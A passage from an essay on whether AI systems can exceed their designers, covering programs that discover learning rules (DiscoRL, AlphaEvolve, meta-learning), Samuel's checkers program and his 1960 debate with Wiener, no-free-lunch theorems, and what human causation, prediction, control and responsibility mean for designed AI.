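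Learned rules have the greatest advantage where people can recognise a right answer but can't state the rule for finding it. Chess players have written about king safety and pawn structure for centuries, and programmers spent years turning this knowledge into formulas. But they couldn't write down how much each consideration counts in every combination with the others. The network estimated this from millions of scored positions, well enough to gain about 250 Elo points.

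The astronomical table is a more modest example. No programmer would think to write a rule for predicting the minute at which an observation ends from the lengths of earlier ones in a column of badly scanned numbers. Anyone who did would need another rule for journal volumes, another for tables of company costs, and so on. Training produced one feature that helps in all these cases, because in each the next token depends on adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9.

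Addition, by contrast, has a rule that takes a few lines to write and covers numbers of any length. A pocket calculator that follows this rule is always right within the range of its display, while Llama3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, gets some sums below 1,000 wrong.

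## How programs design learning algorithms

People wrote the learning rule in all the learning systems described so far. A programmer typed the rule that changes the spam filter's weights, and DeepMind's team wrote the formula by which AlphaZero's network learned from its games. Premise 2 also allows longer chains, in which a person writes a program that produces another program. Researchers have built such chains for learning rules using a method called *meta-learning*, in which one learning process produces the learning rule of another.

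| What people write | What goes in | What comes out | What people still fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | A case, such as a new message | A decision | The whole rule |
| A learning rule | Examples or rewards | The parameters of a model | The learning rule, the objective, the architecture and the choice of data |
| A procedure that trains a learning rule | The results of many learners on many tasks | The parameters of the learning rule | The tasks, the measure of success, the form of the learning rule and the outer procedure |
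| A program that gets a language model to write training code, and tests it | Existing code and its scores | New training code | The evaluator, usually the starting code, and which parts may change |

Programs designed other parts of learning systems before they designed whole learning rules. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) mentions neural architecture search, which looks for a good arrangement of layers, and AutoML-Zero, which builds an entire learning algorithm from basic mathematical operations. Both methods represent each candidate design as a graph of connected operations, and a separate algorithm alters the graph to improve its score.

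### Learning the spam filter's step size

The spam filter's learning rule contains one number that the programmer chose, the step size *η*. A program could choose it instead. Suppose the lottery message arrives twice and is spam both times. The weight of "lottery" and the bias start at 0 and each rise by 0.5*η* after the first message. The second message therefore scores *η*, and its penalty is ln(1 + e^(−*η*)), which is 0.31 when *η* is 1.

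To find out whether a different step size would have been better, the program calculates how much each parameter changes when *η* changes, which is 0.5 for both the weight and the bias. It also calculates how much the penalty changes when each parameter changes, which is the estimate minus the label, or 0.73 − 1 = −0.27. It multiplies the two numbers for each parameter and adds the results, which gives 0.5 × (−0.27) + 0.5 × (−0.27) = −0.27. The sum is negative, so a larger step would have lowered the penalty. If the program raises *η* by 0.27 and starts again, the penalty on the second message falls to 0.25.

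The answer depends on the messages. If the second message is the legitimate one about a meeting, only the bias matters, and the same calculation gives 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.31, so a smaller step would have been better. With equal numbers of both cases, the average is 0.02, which slightly favours smaller steps. The programmer who writes this outer procedure no longer chooses the step size, but still chooses the messages, the penalty and the size of the outer steps.

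This procedure tunes one number in a rule that a person wrote. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* introduced a way to learn the whole rule, including what the learner should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. Although the training tasks were toy problems, the resulting rule also worked on Atari games.

### DiscoRL

In 2025, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, many of them from the same line of work at Google DeepMind, applied the idea on a much larger scale in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in Nature. Reinforcement learning means learning from rewards, such as points in a game. The learner, or agent, takes actions in an environment and adjusts its parameters to collect more reward. People have invented many rules for making these adjustments. One of the best known, DQN, trains a network to estimate how much reward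 will follow each action. The target for each estimate is the reward the agent just received plus the network's own estimate for the next situation.

In DiscoRL, a second neural network computes the targets. The agent's network, with parameters *θ*, returns a policy *π*, which is a list of probabilities for the possible actions, and an estimate of each action's value. It also returns two lists of numbers, *y* and *z*, to which the researchers assigned no meaning. The second network, the *meta-network*, has parameters *η*. (The letter is the same as for the step size because it plays the same part, but here it stands for all the numbers that make up the learning rule.) Discovery goes like this:

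1. The meta-network starts with random parameters, so at first it is a random learning rule.
2. Many agents play, each in its own environment.
3. For a short stretch of play, the meta-network takes in the agent's outputs, the rewards and any signal that the game has ended. It processes the stretch from end to beginning, so later events can affect the targets for earlier moments.
4. It returns a target for the policy, *π̂*, and targets for the other two outputs, *ŷ* and *ẑ*.
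5. The agent changes *θ* to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
6. After several such updates, the program calculates how a change in *η* would have affected the agents' rewards, and adjusts *η* to increase them.

In simplified form, the agent reduces

*L*(*θ*) = *D*(*π̂*, *π*) + *D*(*ŷ*, *y*) + *D*(*ẑ*, *z*) + further terms

where the further terms train the value estimate and one more prediction. *D* is a standard measure of the difference between two lists of probabilities, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the agent gives two actions probabilities of 0.5 each and the targets are 0.8 and 0.2, then *D* = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. To reduce it, training pushes the score behind each probability in proportion to target minus output, here +0.3 and −0.3. This is the spam filter's subtraction again, except that the correct answer now comes from the meta-network instead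 of from a person's label.

The direction in which to change *η* is approximately the average over all agents of

∇*η* *θ* · ∇*θ* *J*(*θ*)

where *J*(*θ*) is the total reward that an agent with parameters *θ* can expect. The first factor describes how the agent's parameters would have come out under a slightly different learning rule, and the second how the reward depends on those parameters. This is the calculation from the step-size example, with a reward to raise in place of a penalty to lower, and with a great many parameters in place of one.

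After discovery, the researchers freeze *η* and use the meta-network to train new agents from scratch. They named their first rule Disco57, after the 57 Atari games they discovered it on. Because scores differ widely between games, researchers in this field rescale them so that random play is 0 and a human tester's score is 1, then average the middle half of the results (the interquartile mean). Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86, higher than any published human-designed rule, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026).

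The rule discovered on those 57 games also did well in environments that played no part in its discovery. It beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and its agents would have taken third place in a 2021 competition at NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game. The team then added ProcGen and 30 three-dimensional tasks to the training set and discovered a second rule, Disco103, which was about as good on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. The difficulty of the environments mattered as well as their number. When the team ran the discovery process on simple grid worlds, in which an agent moves from square to square, the rule it produced did much worse on Atari.

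Discovering Disco103 took a lot of computation, with 2,048 processor cores running for 60 hours. But the best rule for Atari emerged after about 600 million steps per game, which according to the paper equals roughly three ordinary experiments per game. Human researchers usually need far more experiments than that to invent a learning rule.

### What people supplied and what they found afterwards

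People chose the rewards, the environments, the measure *D* and the type of network that served as the rule, and they wrote the outer procedure that adjusted *η*. They also gave the agents a value estimate, a concept from decades of human work on reinforcement learning. When they removed this estimate, the discovered rule performed worse.

In *AI that develops its own algorithms*, a commentary in the same journal, Lehman (2025) argues that the main advance came from the human team, who found a way of expressing learning rules that was broad enough to include new ones but smooth enough to search in small steps. Their approach also excludes radically different ideas of reinforcement learning, and widening the search to include them would take new human insights. He adds that the method only makes small improvements to its current rule, which seems unlikely to lead to endless innovation. It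 also takes the reward as given, although nobody knows how to design dependable rewards for complicated real-world tasks.

Within these limits, the researchers left a good deal open. They did not decide what *y* and *z* should mean, and had to investigate this afterwards. They found that the predictions carried information about large upcoming rewards and about how undecided the agent's policy would soon be. The meta-network also used later predictions when setting the targets for earlier ones, as DQN does, though nobody had built this in. Oh and colleagues made the whole process deterministic, so anyone with the code, the settings and enough hardware could reproduce *η* exactly. People therefore put the rule in only in the sense that their code and settings entailed it, since they did not foresee what it would be.

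Others have since studied the discovered rule much as researchers study a trained network. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, examined a memory in Disco103 that persists from one update of an agent to the next. In Catch, a small game about catching a falling ball, Luo multiplied all rewards by a constant. With the memory working, agents learned well for any constant from a thousandth to a thousand. When Luo kept resetting the memory to zero, they learned well only when the constant was at least 1. So the memory helps the rule cope with tiny rewards.

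Luo also found that differences in how much old experience agents store can make a comparison between learning rules misleading. After the effects of the actions in Catch were reversed, agents trained with Disco103 recovered much better than agents trained with DQN, but the DQN agents had been storing more of their outdated experience. When both stored the same amount, DQN did slightly better.

### Random games in place of human ones

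DiscoRL still depended on games made by people. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tried to replace these with games that a program generates. In each game, the situation is a list of 32 numbers between −1 and 1, and a neural network with random, untrained parameters determines how the agent's four actions change them. Half the reward depends on whether the agent picks the action that a second random network selects. The other half is a score that a third random network gives to the resulting situation.

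Many such games would be useless for training, so Gaspard screened them. A game qualified only if a variant of DQN could learn to beat simple strategies, such as always taking the same action. Sixteen of the qualifying games became the training set. A human-designed learning rule therefore helped choose the games used to discover the new rule. Discovery took 225 million steps of play, less than a hundredth of the number used to discover Disco57.

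Gaspard then trained new agents with the discovered rule on 26 games: the sixteen, four more random games and six that people had designed. On all 26, the discovered rule did better than the untrained rule, which is the same meta-network with its original random parameters. It did worse than DQN on every game but one. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, agents scored −185 on average under the untrained rule, 47 under the discovered one and 188 under DQN. Results also varied between agents. In Space Invaders, three of five came close to DQN's average, while the other two did worse than agents under the untrained rule.

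The same comparison included Disco103, which scored 94 in LunarLander and beat DQN on only two of the six human-designed games. This does not contradict the Nature results, because Gaspard used small agents that received a short list of numbers instead of pictures. But it shows that a rule can score highest on Atari and still lose to DQN, a method from 2015, under other conditions.

### When the other players learn too

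DiscoRL's agents learned alone. If another learner is present, its behaviour changes in response to the agent's, and a good learning rule has to allow for this. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a rule using games like the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players who both cooperate get 3 points each, but if one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Learners who just adjust towards more points for themselves often end up permanently defecting against each other.

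Researchers had earlier derived rules by hand for steering the other player's learning, an approach called opponent shaping. Many of those rules require the opponent's parameters or policy. The rule that Lee and colleagues trained uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs. After every match, a meta-network with parameters *η* outputs how much to raise or lower the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation, and the agent's parameters *θ* change to match.

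The DiscoRL calculation would have had to pass through the opponent's learning as well as the agent's, where small errors can grow enormously. So during discovery the researchers instead added random noise to the rule's changes and reinforced those that led to better-than-average results over the rest of the agent's lifetime. In tournaments, the discovered rule had the best average score, ahead of several hand-derived methods that could look at their opponents' policies or parameters. The rule behaved as if it were doing opponent shaping, though nobody had written that into it. The researchers did encourage cooperation, however, by crediting both players with the average of their scores when the rule trained against a copy of itself, which removes any advantage in exploiting the other player.

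Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used Disco103 unchanged and gave its agents partners that were also learning. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07. But when the researchers paired the trained agent with its partner's original, untrained version, the score was 0.12 lower than before any training, because the agent had got slightly worse and the trained partner had made up for it.

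The discovered rule did better in a cooking game in which two agents share a cramped kitchen. Agents trained with MAPPO, a standard human-designed method, averaged 18.5 points with their own partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103's agents averaged 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. Training for eight times as long also moved Disco103 ahead of MAPPO in the navigation task. So a rule discovered with solitary agents can also work for agents that act together, but the team's score alone is not a good measure of whether it does.

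### Which methods of discovery work

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares following the gradient with several other ways to search for a learning rule. In one of these, evolution strategies, a program makes many copies of the rule, adds small random changes to the parameters of each, trains agents with every copy and moves the original's parameters towards those of the copies whose agents did well. The result is still a neural network that people can hardly read. A program can then train another network to imitate it, or look for a short formula that gives similar outputs.

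The researchers also asked a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to propose rules as code. They gave it a human-written rule to start from and, after each proposal, told it that proposal's score. This method needs only tens of trials, while an earlier search that evolved formulas by random changes evaluated 30,000 in a single run.

| Method | Extra trials in the environment | Can people read the result? | Copes with rules that have many inputs |
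|---|---|---|---|
| Training a neural network as the rule | Many | Hardly | Best |
| Copying that network into another of the same size | None | Hardly | Well |
| Fitting a formula to that network | None | Partly | Badly |
| Code from a language model | Few | Yes | Moderately |

No method was best in every experiment. One experiment replaced the part of a standard algorithm that discourages large changes in the agent's policy. The language model's rules did worst on the tasks used in the search but best on new ones, probably because they stayed close to the human-written original. For a simple rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, the language model's code was by far the best. For a rule with many more inputs, it failed completely, and many of its proposals did not run. When the language model started from Adam, the human-designed rule that most of the field uses, its best code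 beat the learned network on new tasks but was very similar to Adam.

Goldie and colleagues conclude that language models can find good learning rules with little compute if there is already a good one to start from. They could not find a suitable starting point for the rule from *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, so they did not use the language model for it. They ran each discovery process only once because of the compute required. Also, o3-mini dates from early 2025, so today's models might well handle more inputs.

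### Language models that write learning algorithms

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, runs a similar search for much longer. It keeps a collection of programs with their scores. It puts some of the better ones into a prompt, and a language model proposes changes to the code. An evaluator written by people then runs and scores each new program, and AlphaEvolve adds the best to the collection. A bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to test, but a fault in the scoring can misdirect the entire search, because the scores determine which programs are kept. DeepMind has used AlphaEvolve to speed up part of the training of Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve uses.

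In 2026, DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve to algorithms that learn games with hidden information, such as poker. The usual method relies on regret, which is how much more another action would have brought than the one the player chose. Suppose you play rock against paper in rock-paper-scissors and lose a point. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won a point, so your regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round, you therefore play paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. You then add the new regrets to the old ones and repeat. If two players do this in a game where one's gain is the other's loss, their average play approaches a strategy that nobody can exploit. Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, does the same at every decision point of a longer game.

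Researchers have improved CFR by hand for years, for instance by giving old regrets less weight. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes VAD-CFR, a variant from AlphaEvolve that adjusts this discounting according to how much the learning process is fluctuating. It beat Discounted Predictive CFR+, a strong earlier version, on standard test games. Unlike DiscoRL's meta-network, VAD-CFR is ordinary code that a person can read and might have written. AlphaEvolve wrote this learning algorithm, but people wrote the CFR method it modifies and chose the games used to test it.

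Lehman expected something like this. He thought language models that can write code might explore learning rules more like a community of human researchers would, and that most of the field preferred this approach to gradients and evolution.

### A learning procedure inside a trained model

Language models also learn in a way that nobody set out to design. Suppose you type "tiva 3 = 7, tiva 5 = 11, tiva 10 = 21, tiva 6 =" into a chatbot. "Tiva" is an invented word, but a good model will answer 13, because doubling the number and adding 1 fits all three examples. It has learned what "tiva" means from the examples. Its parameters have not changed, and if you ask about tiva in a new conversation, it will not be able to tell you the rule. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, because the model learns from its context, the text it has been given.

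In-context learning arises because it helps with the pre-training task. Documents are full of local patterns, such as an invented name in a novel or the layout of a table, and a network that picks them up from earlier text predicts later text better. Part of the mechanism is fairly simple. Some attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Other cases require more than copying, such as Finzi and colleagues' experiment with eight symbols, in which the model had to estimate probabilities from the sequence it was given.

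Some researchers produce this kind of learning on purpose. Lee and colleagues mention RL², a method older than DiscoRL, in which the learning algorithm develops inside the agent's own network. In DiscoRL, the rule is a separate network that people can freeze, copy and use to train new agents. But a language model's in-context procedure is mixed up with everything else the model does, so nobody can take it out and publish it as a file.

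The language model in an automated design search can learn in context. When Goldie and colleagues showed o3-mini how its earlier proposals had scored, the model's parameters did not change, so any learning from those scores happened in context. In this kind of search, a learning procedure that nobody designed helps to design new learning procedures.

### Automation in the laboratories

AI companies now use language models for much of the work of building AI, though most of the figures on this come from the companies themselves. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. That code includes much besides learning algorithms, and the figure does not show who decided what the code should do. Anthropic addressed that question more directly in September 2026, when it estimated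 that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claims to have an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. Individual researchers also use such tools. Gaspard, who works independently, notes that generative AI helped write the software, run the experiments and draft the paper.

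An outside test had more mixed results. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. A program such as AlphaEvolve can test thousands of candidates because an evaluator scores each one automatically. No such evaluator exists to check whether a piece of research answers its question, so people who knew the subject had to judge the results.

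## Where the chain of designers ends

Every chain of programs that produces an AI system begins with one that a person wrote. Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel argued in the journal *Science* in 1960 about what follows from this. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Samuel was an engineer at IBM. Both had in mind a program Samuel had written that learned to beat him at checkers.

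### How the checkers program set its weights

Samuel published the details in an IBM journal in July 1959. He estimated that examining every line of play would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices and take 10²¹ centuries, so the program, like Stockfish, combined a search with an evaluation. It scored the positions the search reached, then worked backwards, assuming that each side would pick its best move. The score was a weighted sum, like the spam filter's. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features of a position that might matter, and the program used 16 at a time. He left the program to determine how much each feature counted and whether it was good or bad.

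The spam filter learns from labels, but nobody labels checkers positions. Samuel's solution was to let a later score correct an earlier one. At each turn, the program compared the score it had given the position at its previous turn with a new score, which it got by looking ahead from the current position. He called the difference delta. If the old score was 6 and the new one is 10, delta is +4. The old score was then probably too low, and the features that had counted in the program's favour deserved more weight. (DQN's targets, which include the network's own next estimate, use a similar idea.)

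For each feature the program kept a number *C* between −1 and 1, which recorded how often the sign of the feature's contribution had matched the sign of delta. In simplified form, the rule was

*C* ← *C* + (*s* − *C*)/*N*

where *s* is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and *N* starts at 16 and rises in stages to 256. If *C* is 0.20 and *N* is 16, a match raises *C* to 0.25 and a mismatch lowers it to about 0.13. The feature with the largest *C* got the maximum weight. The others got a fraction of it, always a power of one half. If the leading feature had a *C* of 0.6 and another had 0.25, for example, the ratio was between 2 and 3, so the weaker feature got (1/2)², or a quarter, of the maximum. When a feature's *C* became negative, the program reversed the sign of its weight. Features that kept coming last went to the back of a reserve list, and others took their place.

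A scoring formula could pass this check without being any good. If it only counted the squares on the board, the score would never change and delta would always be zero. Samuel prevented this by adding a term himself, the difference in pieces between the two sides, which the program could not remove or alter. He also fixed its sign. With the opposite sign, he wrote, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces.

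For much of its practice the program played against itself, as two players called Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same ones for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero so that it wouldn't stay stuck with poor weights. In the first 28 test games, at least twenty different features had the largest weight at some point, and the learning was erratic. Samuel changed several details, and in the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. For part of that time, a programming error had stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's weights, so Beta was an easier opponent than he had planned. After 13 or 14 games of the second series, the program found that many features had started with the wrong sign.

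According to Samuel, a program could learn to play better than its author in 8 or 10 hours of playing time. Wiener gave the time as 10 to 20 hours in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) and as "a day or so" in *God and Golem, Inc*, which he finished in 1963. The argument does not depend on the exact number of hours. In the later book, Wiener also reported that Samuel was no expert and that, after some instruction and practice, Samuel could beat the program again.

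According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Samuel's work created a false impression that checkers was a solved game, so researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years. Yet Samuel wrote in a follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that the improved program still could not outplay the masters. Overtaking Samuel, an amateur, for a time was a modest achievement, but it is enough to refute the claim that a program can never play better than the person who wrote it.

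### What Wiener and Samuel disagreed about

Wiener began his article with premise 3, almost word for word. He wrote that many people believe it and infer that a machine must always remain subject to its makers. He rejected both ideas and proposed that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which makes them effective and dangerous.

Wiener wrote that people can perhaps, in principle, understand any machine eventually, but that they may do so only after it has finished its task. A driver who fully understands how to brake will still hit the wall if he reacts too slowly. Wiener also expected the chain to get longer. The simplest game-playing machines score moves with fixed weights, and Samuel's revised its weights with experience. The next kind would also learn better ways of revising them. He saw no definite limit to the number of such levels, though he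 thought that for a long time there would always be some level at which the brain did better.

Samuel replied in September 1960. In the central passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except when it malfunctions. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel accepted Wiener's levels, agreeing that a program might change its rules, or the rules for changing them, and that one machine might even design and build a better one. But he held that a machine could do none of this until someone had instructed it how to proceed. He concluded that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion and people act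 as mechanically as machines do.

Samuel denied that the machine had aims of its own. His position is easy to mistake for the sceptical argument because he uses its best-known sentence, but he never disputed that the program he had written beat him. Two decades later, Samuel (1981) expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had once thought beyond them, and he praised their speed and reliability. He still thought Wiener had an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that people who shared it blamed the computer for human failings.

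Wiener had little need to disagree with Samuel that a machine's purpose comes from people. He warned that people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. In his example, a machine learns strategy from war games. If the scoring rules do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival, even though people supplied its purpose. Samuel's fixed term for the pieces shows the same problem on a small scale, since one wrong sign would have made the program expert at losing.

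In *God and Golem*, Wiener granted that in one sense the designer had built all the program's unexpected intelligence into it. But he said the designer need not have foreseen its new habits, because if Samuel had foreseen them, he should have had no trouble beating it. That inference is a little hasty, since people often lose to opponents whose habits they know well. Still, as with AlphaZero, what the code entails is different from what somebody foresaw, and Samuel's reply doesn't change that.

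### An endless regress and a finite chain

The sceptical argument is sometimes confused with a more ambitious one, which holds that anything intelligent must have got its intelligence from an intelligent designer. On this principle, an intelligent program needs a programmer, who also needs a designer, who needs another, and so on without end. Human intelligence would then be impossible unless the series of designers had no beginning. Someone who stops the regress at an intelligence that nobody designed, such as God or the human species, has accepted that intelligence can exist without a designer.

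Biologists have a well-supported account of how natural selection produced human brains, although nothing in the process was intelligent or had a goal. Natural selection needs only offspring that resemble their parents, small heritable differences, and unequal chances of survival. Wiener called it a kind of learning by the race, as opposed to the individual.

Premise 2 doesn't need the endless regress, only a finite chain that starts with people. Such a chain is easy to establish. A program that designs another program has to exist before it, and there were no electronic computers before the twentieth century. If we trace any AI system back through the programs that designed it, we therefore reach, in a finite number of steps, a program that no other program wrote. For example, programmers often compile a new version of a compiler with the previous version, but somebody had to write the machine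 instructions at the start of the series by hand.

So premise 2 is true, but it only means that humans came first in the chain. It doesn't follow that they set a limit for the algorithms that come later. Samuel, for example, designed his program directly and still lost to it.

Wiener compared Samuel's games against his own checkers program with the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, in which God contends with the Devil, one of his own creatures. If the creature owes all its powers to an omnipotent creator, the contest looks like a sham. Wiener asked whether any creator, even a limited one, can play a serious game against his own creature. Samuel's program shows that a limited creator can, and that he may lose.

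### Samuel's dilemma, applied to people

Samuel argued that anyone who believes a machine has a will must either believe in magic or deny that humans have a will. The same reasoning applies to a child. She did not choose her genes, and her parents and teachers gave her a language, most of her beliefs and many of her aims. She works out new aims from these, using habits of thought she also inherited or was taught. In Samuel's terms, these new aims are subsidiary intentions, which she derives by rules she did not specify. If this description shows that a machine has no will, it seems to show the same about her. Samuel saw this difficulty and allowed that his article and Wiener's might both have been mechanically determined, but he refused to believe it.

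His dilemma leaves out a third answer, compatibilism. Compatibilists hold that people can act of their own free will even if earlier causes determine what they do, for instance when they act on their own reasons and would have acted differently if those reasons had been different. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 59% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards this view. For a compatibilist, will is real and requires no magic, and whether a machine could have one depends mainly on how the machine works. This doesn't mean that the checkers program had a will, since it could not get bored with checkers or consider whether winning was worthwhile.

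A defender of Samuel can point to several differences between the child and the program:

- Nobody designed her genes for a purpose, so her aims are not somebody else's aims at second hand.
- Samuel could stop the program, copy it, or return it to an earlier state, and no teacher can do this to a pupil.
- The child can question the aims she grew up with, while the program could not alter the term that defined its task.
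- She has experiences and needs, and things can go well or badly for her.

The absence of a designer seems to be the most important difference, but it is hard to say why it should matter. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a goddess who assembles a fertilised egg so that, thirty years later, the man who grows from it will do a particular thing she wants. Many people feel that he does not do it freely. But if natural causes had produced the same egg, the man would have had the same thoughts and done the same thing. Some philosophers conclude that the goddess's plan makes no difference to his freedom, some conclude that people determined by natural causes are not free either, and others deny that the two cases are alike.

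The ability to copy and reset a program is a real difference, but it concerns other people's power over the machine. The fixed aim was a feature of this one program, and Samuel allowed that later programs might change their own rules. The last difference may be the best reason to deny that the program had a will, but it has nothing to do with who wrote the program. Even if Samuel is right about will, that does little to support the sceptical argument, because the program still beat him.

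### What no learner can do without

Samuel's requirement that someone tell the machine how to proceed has better support in mathematics. In 1996 David Wolpert published one of the results now known as *no-free-lunch theorems*. It implies that examples alone never justify a prediction about a new case. A small spam filter shows why.

Suppose the filter's list has only three words, each either present in a message or absent from it. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of message. Suppose also that all messages of the same kind have the same correct label, and that the training data cover six of the eight kinds. There are four possible ways to label the other two, and all four fit the training data perfectly. The table shows how many of the two unseen kinds each of two predictors would label correctly.

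| True labels of the two unseen kinds | Predictor that says "spam, spam" | Predictor that says "spam, honest" |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, spam | 2 | 1 |
| Spam, honest | 1 | 2 |
| Honest, spam | 1 | 0 |
| Honest, honest | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The two remaining predictors, "honest, spam" and "honest, honest", also average 1 out of 2. Either label for an unseen kind is right in two of the four rows, however the predictor chose it. Careful statistics, tossing a coin and always betting against the pattern in the data therefore do equally well on average. Wolpert proved the general result that, averaged over all possible ways of labelling the inputs, every learning method has the same expected error on inputs it hasn't seen.

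Practical learners succeed because they do not treat all the rows alike. They have an *inductive bias*, a set of assumptions that favours some generalisations over others that fit the same data. The spam filter's bias comes partly from its formula. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label eight kinds of message, but a weighted sum with a threshold can produce only 104 of them. For instance, it cannot block the messages that contain exactly one of "lottery" and "meeting" while letting through those that contain both or neither. Whoever chose the formula ruled out the other 152 before the first message arrived.

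A program can also learn an inductive bias, which is one way to describe meta-learning. A program could study a million other filtering tasks, design a learning rule from them, and apply the rule to the six labelled kinds. It would still have to give one of four possible answers about the other two kinds, so it would also average 1 out of 2. Its experience would help only if the new task resembled the old ones, and the old tasks cannot guarantee that. Meta-learning therefore moves the inductive bias up a level without removing it. In DiscoRL, the bias lay in the games, the form of the rule and the other parts that people had fixed.

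This is the strongest technical argument that some human contribution always remains at the top of the chain. But Wolpert's result shows only that some bias has to come from outside the data, not that a person has to supply it; animals, for example, get theirs from evolution. The result also doesn't show how much bias a learner needs, and later work suggests that it may be surprisingly little.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues object to the average over all labellings. With many inputs, almost every labelling is as patternless as a series of coin tosses, and nobody expects to learn from those. Real data usually have patterns and therefore short descriptions, so a learner that prefers short descriptions can do well on many unrelated problems. Neural networks seem to have this preference.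 Goldblum and colleagues showed that networks designed for images could also compress unrelated data, and that language models gave higher probability to simple sequences even when their parameters were still random.

If they are right, the people at the top don't need to know much about each problem. They can supply one general preference, and a program can choose among architectures by testing them on data. But a preference for simplicity is still an inductive bias. The reason to trust it is that the world has mostly turned out to be orderly so far, but David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that past experience can't prove that the future will resemble it. This is a problem for human scientists as much as for machines.

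Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, make a different objection. Wolpert's result treats a learning algorithm as a direct mapping from data to predictions, so each algorithm has its own bias, which needs justification. Many standard algorithms instead take two inputs, the data and a *model*, which here means a set of candidate rules. The bias is in the model, and one can justify the algorithm relative to whatever model it receives.

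Suppose someone supplies 1,000 candidate spam filters, and the algorithm picks the one with the fewest mistakes on 10,000 labelled messages. If those messages and the future mail are independent draws from the same source, a standard bound guarantees, with 95% probability, that the chosen filter's error rate is within 5 percentage points of the best candidate's. The bound holds for any source. If all the candidates are bad, the choice will be bad too, as the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest. On this account, people are responsible for the set of candidates, unless something else supplied it, and the guarantee about choosing from that set follows from a proof.

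### Four things that "people designed it" can claim

Wiener and Samuel could both say that a person had designed the checkers program. That statement may mean that the person caused the program to exist, can predict what it does, can control it, or is responsible for it.

The claim that the chain of designers ends with humans is true as a claim about causal origin, however long the chain gets, because the later programs would not exist without the people who wrote the first one. But this is a weak claim, since Samuel's checkers program would not exist without his parents either, and nobody calls them its designers.

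Designers lose the ability to predict the results much sooner. Samuel could not have said in advance which features would have the largest weights, even though his chain had only one link. A longer chain makes prediction harder, because nobody foresaw the learning rule either. Still, Samuel could be confident that his program would play legal moves and favor those that kept its pieces, much as engineers today can estimate a language model's overall error before they train it.

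Control is different from prediction, because people can often stop or replace something they cannot predict. When learning went wrong, Samuel could return the program to an earlier state by hand. Wiener thought the difficulty was knowing when to step in. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about their position, so he cannot stand. He also described a bottle factory whose machines aim only at maximum output. The owner can switch them off at any time, but he may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have done so six months earlier.

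Human control depends less on the number of programs in the chain than on where people are in it. If a person thoroughly tests the last program in a chain of ten before anyone uses it, that person has a good deal of control. The owner of the bottle factory may have only one program, but he has lost control because the news reaches him too late. A long chain makes testing harder when nobody can say what the final program should do.

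It is less clear what happens to responsibility. People usually hold someone responsible only for what that person could foresee and influence. In *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that when a machine learns after it leaves the factory, neither its manufacturer nor its user meets this condition, because neither can predict what it will do. Blaming either of them would be unjust, so there may be nobody to blame. Society then has to give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

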